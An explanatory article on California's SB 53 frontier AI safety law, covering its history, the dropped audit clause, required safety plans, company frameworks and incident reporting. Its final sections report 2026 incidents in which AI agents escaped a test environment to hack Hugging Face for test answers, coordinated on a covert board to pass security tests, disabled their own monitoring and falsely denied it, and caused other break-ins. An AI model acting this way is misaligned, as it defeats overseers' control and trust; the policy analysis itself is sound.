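# Safety Plans and Independent Oversight of Frontier AI Developers: California's Law and the Case for Third-Party Checks

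## How California came to require safety plans but not audits

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law covering developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They do not have to let anyone outside the company check the plan or whether they follow it. An earlier draft required a yearly audit by an independent firm, but legislators removed that requirement about two weeks before the final votes.

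### Frontier models and the developers the law covers

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad set of data and designed for general use, so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Under SB 53, a foundation model counts as a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in total. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once and spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

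A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements, including the safety plan, apply only to large frontier developers. The others must provide a short factual report on each model they release and report serious incidents. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* listed five companies over both thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

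The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), whose staff analyzed the bill in September, explained the focus on frontier models by reasoning that progress in AI has come mostly from scaling up the resources used in training, so the models trained with the most computation are generally the most capable. The committee also considered how such models could add to existing dangers. A search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model, in the committee's view, can pull that information together and guide a novice through steps that used to require an expert. According to CalMatters' transcript of a July hearing, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, also explained the thresholds as a way to avoid covering startups.

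The harm that the law addresses is narrow. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
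- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices. It also would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice in separate conversations, because the injuries would not come from one incident.

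### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The bill went well beyond disclosure. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, a standard close to the ordinary legal duty of reasonable care. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have been illegal. Each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor to assess its compliance, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have helped set the auditing standards. The state attorney general could have demanded unredacted records. If a model caused death, injury or damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the penalty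 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense.

The industry fought the bill hard. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered their opposition. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for the most basic tasks, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He agreed, however, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols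 "must be adopted."

The passages of the veto message that the Assembly committee reproduced do not mention audits. Opponents of SB 53 later spoke as if audits had been part of the case against SB 1047. Audits were part of the industry's case, but it is less clear that they were among Newsom's reasons for the veto.

### The June 2025 report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a better-founded approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and people on every side of the later debate have quoted its motto, "trust but verify."

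On the trust half, the group argued that AI developers, who know more about their models than anyone else, should have to disclose what they learn about the risks. It cited tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

The group argued for verification by outsiders because developers can disclose only what they know, and with a technology this new and this quickly adopted, they alone do not understand the risks well enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted this argument at length when it took up SB 53 in July. The group distinguished a first party (the developer), a second party (a contractor working for the developer) and a third party with no such tie. It noted that thousands of third parties are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, notice different problems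 and have no commercial ties to the developer. The group also expected companies to benefit, since verified good practice could reduce their exposure to lawsuits and lead them to compete on safety.

Most of this is an argument for having outsiders test *models*. An audit of whether a company follows its own procedures is related but different, and not all of the report's reasons apply to it. For instance, the thousands of willing testers would be no help in reading a company's internal records. Under the group's definitions, an auditor whom the developer hires and pays might look more like a second party than a third. The group also reported public comments on its March draft that outside evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the systems they wanted to examine.

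The group had reservations about both of the measures that SB 53 ended up using to decide which developers to regulate. It thought a computing threshold might work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model. Trade associations quoted that warning to Wiener in September, and they had a point. Newsom's complaint about which companies SB 1047 targeted applies about as well to SB 53, since the two bills target nearly the same companies and differ mainly in how much they require of them.

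### The audit clause

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no audit requirement. The committee's staff pointed out that the working group had called for independent assessment, and that New York's legislature had just passed a bill requiring audits, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They compared a developer assessing itself to a student grading his own exam. Wiener agreed to amend the bill, and the committee approved it 10–0 on July 16, even though the tech industry had renewed its objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported.

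The new clause would have required every large developer to retain an independent auditor from January 1, 2030, and at least once a year after that. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety plan over the past year, and whether any part of the plan was too unclear to tell. The company would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. The company would have kept the full report for five years, and the attorney general would have received a high-level summary within 30 days. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

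This was a modest check, because a company with a weak plan would have passed if the plan was clearly written and the company followed it faithfully. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for theclause by describing auditors who would judge whether developers use appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risks, but the clause did not require them to do so.

The committee delayed the audit requirement to 2030 because there were too few auditors. It acknowledged that the market was underdeveloped and argued that government should help to create one rather than wait for an accident to prompt firms to enter. A legal requirement with four years' notice, it said, would give them a reason to do so.

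The trade associations still opposed the audits. On August 12 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Newsom that it had "major concerns" about the newly added audits, which it called one of the problems with SB 1047, and asked him to veto the bill if it reached him in that form. Nine days later the Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in more detail in a letter to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. It wrote that there were few established ways to choose a competent auditor and no accepted standards for an auditor to apply, and it doubted that a few years would fix this. It also said an audit would expose trade secrets, and perhaps customers' personal data or the AI system itself, to an outside firm. The alliance preferred that companies assess themselves.

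The lack of standards makes it hard to judge whether an AI system is safe, but the audit clause required an easier judgment, whether a company had done what it promised. The alliance also complained that the summary sent to the attorney general had no trade-secret protection. That complaint seems overstated, because the July amendments exempted the summaries from public-records requests and barred the attorney general from publishing trade secrets in an annual report. The concern about what the auditor itself would see is harder to dismiss.

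The audit clause was still in the bill on August 20, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) listed it among the bill's provisions. On August 29 the committee passed the bill with amendments, after the closed deliberations it holds twice a year on hundreds of bills at once. A few days later, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the clause had been removed "entirely" the week before. Cost to the state seems a poor explanation for the removal, because the committee's estimate of the bill's state costs attributed no amount specifically to the audits.

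In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the deletion of the audit requirement first among changes made "to address opposition concerns," but did not name the opponents. The list also includes the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade association. When the newspaper asked who had been behind particular edits, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

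TechNet (2025) wanted the auditor requirements "fully deleted" from a different bill, AB 1018, which dealt with automated decisions, arguing that an AI auditing industry barely existed. This is only suggestive, and the governor's role is even less clear. At a September 11 hearing, Wiener and a witness for one of his bill's sponsors both said they had negotiated the latest amendments with Newsom's administration (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Neither mentioned audits, and when Wiener went through the changes, he left out the removal of the audit requirement. The evidence supports saying that organized industry objected to the audits and that the Legislature gave way, but it does not show which company or official asked for the removal.

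The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it the next day by 29 to 8. Anthropic, the one large developer to back it publicly, wrote to the committee that SB 53 implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements. Transformer had already judged the bill to be more "trust" than "verify," since catching a company in breach of its own plan would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. This is slightly too strong, because outside researchers can test a model after its release and compare the results with what the company published, but it seems right about anything that happens inside the company. The late amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, including, as the committee noted, any outside testers and auditors.

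The law still requires a large frontier developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to report the extent to which they took part in assessing each new model. It sets no minimum for their involvement, so a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that it had used none.

SB 53 therefore requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, but not to let anyone else check that they do. Suppose a company's plan promises two weeks of testing before every release to see whether the model would help with biological weapons. The company must publish that promise and keep it, and it breaks the law if it lies about having done so. If the law also required outside checks, someone who does not work at the company could ask to see the test records. Illinois and California both returned to the subject of outside checks in 2026 with laws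 on AI auditors.

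## What a safety plan must contain and how it binds the company

AI companies wrote safety plans before any law required them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar plans. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. SB 53 made such plans mandatory. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that the major developers already published plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

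### The ten topics

A safety plan must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The full list is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws.

The plan must explain how the developer sets its *thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests whether a model has reached one. A threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The plan must also explain what safeguards the developer applies based on the test results, such as filters that block dangerous answers or limits on who can use the model. Finally, it must explain how the developer reviews the results and safeguards when deciding whether to release the model.

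That review must also cover any decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, though the law does not define "extensively." The developer must separately describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The plan must also describe how the developer protects unreleased *model weights* from outsiders and its own staff. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the company's filters. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the plan must describe how it identifies and responds to them.

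The remaining topics concern how the developer runs the plan: internal governance to make sure staff carry out the procedures, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, the use of national and international standards and industry best practices, and updates to the plan. For updates, the developer must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

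The law sets no minimum for any of these and does not specify a threshold, a test or an acceptable level of risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for employees of AI companies, compares California's rules with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A company that signs the European code must protect its models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, while in California a company need only describe whatever security practices it has. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch," which seems fair.

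SB 53's definitions may set a weak minimum for what a plan must contain. The law defines the plan as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk, and it penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document." A page of good intentions might not qualify, but the law gives the attorney general no way to measure how much detail is enough.

### How the company's own words become binding

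A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish its plan. The company writes the rules itself, and no agency has to approve them. But breaking them violates state law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Kodama and Chen warned employees that this covers the security practices a company announces as well as its testing.

The case for this design is that the technology changes faster than legislation. A test written into law in 2025 might have been useless a year later, while a company can replace its tests whenever better ones appear. Anthropic gave flexibility as one reason for endorsing the bill. The drawback is that a company that has to obey its own rules has a reason to write easy ones.

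A company can also change its plan. It must review the plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate." If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change. A company could therefore loosen a rule on June 1, release a model under the looser rule on June 2, and publish both the change and its reasons on July 1. The law does not make clear whether the old version, still on the company's website, binds the company in the meantime. It also sets no standard for the justification and gives no one the power to reject a bad one.

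A developer may redact from the published version whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed description of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. It does not need anyone's permission to redact, and if it redacts a commitment, the public cannot tell whether the company is keeping that commitment.

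SB 53 also bars every frontier developer, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about whether they are carrying out or complying with their plans, either. Both bans apply outside official documents, so a blog post or an interview could violate them. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a claim but had ignored three warnings from staff that it was wrong would probably meet the good-faith requirement but not the reasonableness requirement.

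### A precise plan and a vague one

Suppose two large frontier developers, Alder and Birch, have built equally capable models and are worried about hacking.

Alder's plan is precise. An outside firm will test every new model for at least 20 working days before release. If the model succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, Alder will not release the model until the company can verify the identity of every customer who uses the advanced hacking features. The threshold and the identity checks come from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies. Birch's plan is one sentence: Birch assesses hacking abilities as appropriate, applies safeguards proportionate to the risk, and may consult outside experts.

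| What the company does | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model after 18 working days of outside testing | Breaks the law, because it promised 20 | Complies |
| Releases it after one week of testing by its own staff | Breaks the law | Probably complies |
| Finds that the model can solve the eight-hour problems, and releases it with filters but no identity checks | Breaks the law | Probably complies, if it can defend the filters as proportionate |
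| Does no testing and adds no safeguards | Breaks the law | Probably breaks the law |
| Finds the model dangerous and tells the public it is harmless | Breaks the law | Breaks the law |

Alder's eighteen days of outside testing are very likely safer than Birch's week of testing by its own staff, yet Alder breaks the law and Birch probably does not. Alder has given the attorney general a number to check. To win a case against Birch, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a week of testing was not "appropriate," and Birch would bring its own experts to argue that it was.

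Honest mistakes are also riskier for Alder. Suppose a bug in the testing software makes both models look weaker than they are, and both companies publish the wrong score. If the mistake was reasonable, neither has made an unlawful false statement. But Alder has also broken its plan by releasing a model above its threshold without identity checks, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a court might well be lenient.

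In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged, plausibly, that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The lapses caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but if the policy had been a safety plan under SB 53, each one could have led to a penalty, and Anthropic's lawyers would have had a strong reason to ask for looser wording.

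Vague wording can also hurt a company. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance and that its safety report on the model had clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The ambiguity gave OpenAI a defense, but it also let critics read the framework in a way that OpenAI says it never intended. A precise rule would have made it easier to tell who was right.

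Alder could also avoid the penalty by cutting its 20 days to five before the release. It would have to tell the public about the change and give a reason, and for a company that cares about its reputation, this may be a bigger deterrent than the penalty.

### The plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document to comply with the law and another that they describe as going further. In December 2025, Anthropic named its new Frontier Compliance Framework as its plan under SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published its plan under the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026. It kept its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for practices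 that go beyond what the law requires.

If only the legal document counts as the safety plan, a company can put its boldest promises in its voluntary policy and break them without violating its duty to follow the plan. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports that reading, because the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. The attorney general might disagree, because the law defines a plan by its contents and not by its title. Either way, the law bans false statements, so a company that claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it was not could still be in violation.

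**Thresholds.** OpenAI and Anthropic both define a threshold for biological and chemical weapons in words, without a test score. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good idea because if OpenAI compared each model with the latest tools, including other AI models, every new release might seem to add little, however dangerous the tools had become. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a similar threshold for models that give people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree significant help in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

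The two documents differ more on what happens next. Anthropic commits to filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, controls on which users can bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. OpenAI's legal plan does not attach particular safeguards to each tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" ones and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels." It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing all the evidence together. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is the cautious choice. Still, an outsider with every test result could not tell from the plan whether OpenAI had to hold a model back.

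Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its policy, a model would reach one of the levels for AI research if it could fully automate a research team's work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of company policies. Google DeepMind also set two levels for models that might reason their way around human control. It required automated monitoring at the first, but had not yet worked out what to do at the second.

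**Third parties.** OpenAI's legal plan says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts." The word "may" leaves OpenAI free not to do so, so it cannot break this promise. But OpenAI has also signed the European code, which Kodama and Chen say requires outside evaluators for each new model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Google DeepMind says on its website that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate."

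Anthropic promises more in its voluntary policy. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. It also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must see a virtually complete copy of that report and comment on it publicly if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge Anthropic's conclusions. The reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic could be caught breaking these commitments, but SB 53 probably does not require it to keep them because they are in the voluntary policy.

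Google DeepMind's plan has become somewhat stronger since January 2026. The version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) published on April 17 added a second kind of threshold, called tracked capability levels, and a stricter security standard. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall, but found its new governance section thin and said the company still relied on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

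OpenAI's new legal plan is harder to rate as stronger or weaker. It covers the manipulation of public opinion, which SB 53 does not require, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The plan looks narrower than the law on internal use. SB 53 requires a plan to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases," and only for risks that a model circumvents oversight.

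Anthropic made the biggest retreat. When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment on February 24, 2026, arguing that if one company paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could end up less safe. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Semafor. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. GovAI, an AI governance research center, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards and had added the regular risk reports and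 a public list of safety goals.

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, but it applied equally when the company first made the promise. SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the policy was voluntary. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal plan, the law would have required only a new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic (2026) published both on the same day. The law does little more than ensure that companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly," which Anthropic had praised it for two months earlier.

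Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July it committed to disclosing when it redacts the public version of a report, but it now promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The July revision also changed the threshold for automating AI research. Under the new wording, a model does not cross it if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. The same threshold helps determine when an outside review is compulsory, so the change also removed one situation in which Anthropic might have had to commission one.

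## Reports on models, internal use and incidents

Besides publishing a safety plan, frontier developers must report on the models they release, the risks of the models they use themselves, and serious incidents. Only the reports on released models are public. The rest go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns.

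| Channel | Who reports | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
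| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Cal OES, and any state or federal officials it chooses to share the report with |
| Urgent incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The police or another suitable authority |
| Whistleblower disclosure | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they choose | At any time | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |

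### Transparency reports

According to the text of the law in AGORA, every frontier developer must publish a report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on a product page anyway. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety plans. They may put all of this in a system card, the long technical document that AI companies already publish with major models, so the extra work should be small.

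The duty arises only when a company makes a model available to others for use. Giving a model to outside testers or using it inside the company does not count. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. Unreleased models can also do damage. According to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), OpenAI's break-in at another AI company in July 2026 involved one model that was already public and another still in testing.

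### Confidential summaries of internal use

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law does not prescribe a form or length for the summary. A developer that had made no assessment would apparently have nothing to send, although its safety plan must describe how it assesses these risks.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Legislators made them confidential in September 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that responded to the bill's opponents. Nobody can obtain the summaries through a public-records request. The law lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the governor, legislators and other agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use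 summaries. The law also gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model evaded a company's monitors might help a thief or a competitor. But few people who could tell a strong assessment from a weak one work at an emergency agency. Most work at AI companies or in outside research groups, and the outside researchers cannot see the summaries.

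### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large frontier developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. The law does not protect employees who take their concerns to a journalist.

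San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that SB 53 protects employees only if harm has already occurred or they can predict a catastrophe. This seems too harsh, because the requirement of actual injury comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which this part of the law uses only to determine which employees are covered. Other employees can still use California's older whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53.

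However, the newspaper is right that the protected group is small. SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who believes that a model is dangerous but knows of no broken law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that the sponsors had tried to balance public protection against the companies' fear of losing trade secrets.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

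A frontier developer must report an event to the state if it fits one of these descriptions:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes, and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

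Every category but the last requires actual harm. This was also a late change: the Assembly committee recorded that the September amendments had narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm," and the San Francisco Public Press reported that companies no longer had to report a theft unless it led to physical harm.

The short incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES must review only those from developers. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the law sets a penalty only for large ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

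### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in the law's first year involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had left a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The agents were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported. METR, which investigated the episode, found that 1,200 agents had been active without authorization during July, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards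 on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026).

The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But Freedman and Hadfield wrote that OpenAI says it also noticed the activity.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The models had taken data from one company and left malware at another, and nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic disclosed this in July, and Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterward.

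The breach of an Australian government portal took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the portal, which holds data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

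In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November four advocacy groups sued five AI companies. Their complaint (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026) cites press reports that Anthropic models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

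### Why a break-in may not be reportable

None of the July disclosures triggered SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cited reporting by Politico. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This conclusion is hard to dispute for most of the definition.

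**Weights.** The published accounts of these break-ins do not describe anyone taking a frontier model's weights, so this category does not apply. Even if the agents had taken some, the company would have had to report it only if someone was hurt as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until the theft led to an injury, by which time the warning would be much less useful.

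**Catastrophic risk.** The Hugging Face attack seems to fit two kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents evaded their developer's control. But the definition also sets a minimum scale of harm. Stolen data could count toward its $1 billion threshold, because the law includes intangible property, but neither this attack nor the Medicare breach appears to have come close. It seems a stretch to argue that a catastrophic risk "materializes" whenever a dangerous kind of attack takes place, however little damage it does, because the scale of the harm is what makes the risk catastrophic.

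**Loss of control** is, in ordinary language, the best description of what happened at Hugging Face. SB 53 does not define the phrase and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one appears to have been hurt in any of the 2026 cases. The rule can produce strange results. A developer would have to report an escaped agent that caused one person to break a wrist, but not one that copied a million people's medical records without hurting anyone, unless that event fit another category. An attack on a hospital could also injure patients by delaying their treatment, but establishing that might take months, and the 15-day reporting period does not start until the developer discovers the incident.

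The **deception** category does not require an injury, and the state's conclusion about it is more open to argument. METR found that the agents had used a covert message board to discuss ways of passing security tests. OpenAI seems to have been testing what its models could do, rather than whether they would deceive the company, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The attack also seems to have demonstrated increased risk, since OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

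On the other hand, an agent can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone, and the law does not specify how much added risk counts as "materially" more. The developer has to make that judgment first, and it has a reason to decide that the added risk falls short.

A later case fits the wording better. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were apparently doing ordinary work, not being tested for deception. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. If that is the cause, the case probably does not show increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise, OpenAI may have had 15 days to report it. The public cannot find out whether it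 did, because incident reports are exempt from records requests.

### What the state knows

Freedman and Hadfield argued that the public knew about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI companies. The claim is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and could have gone public, and outside researchers have found some later incidents. But it seems right about Anthropic's three break-ins, which had gone unnoticed for months.

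California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use other legal powers to learn more. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On November 16 he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

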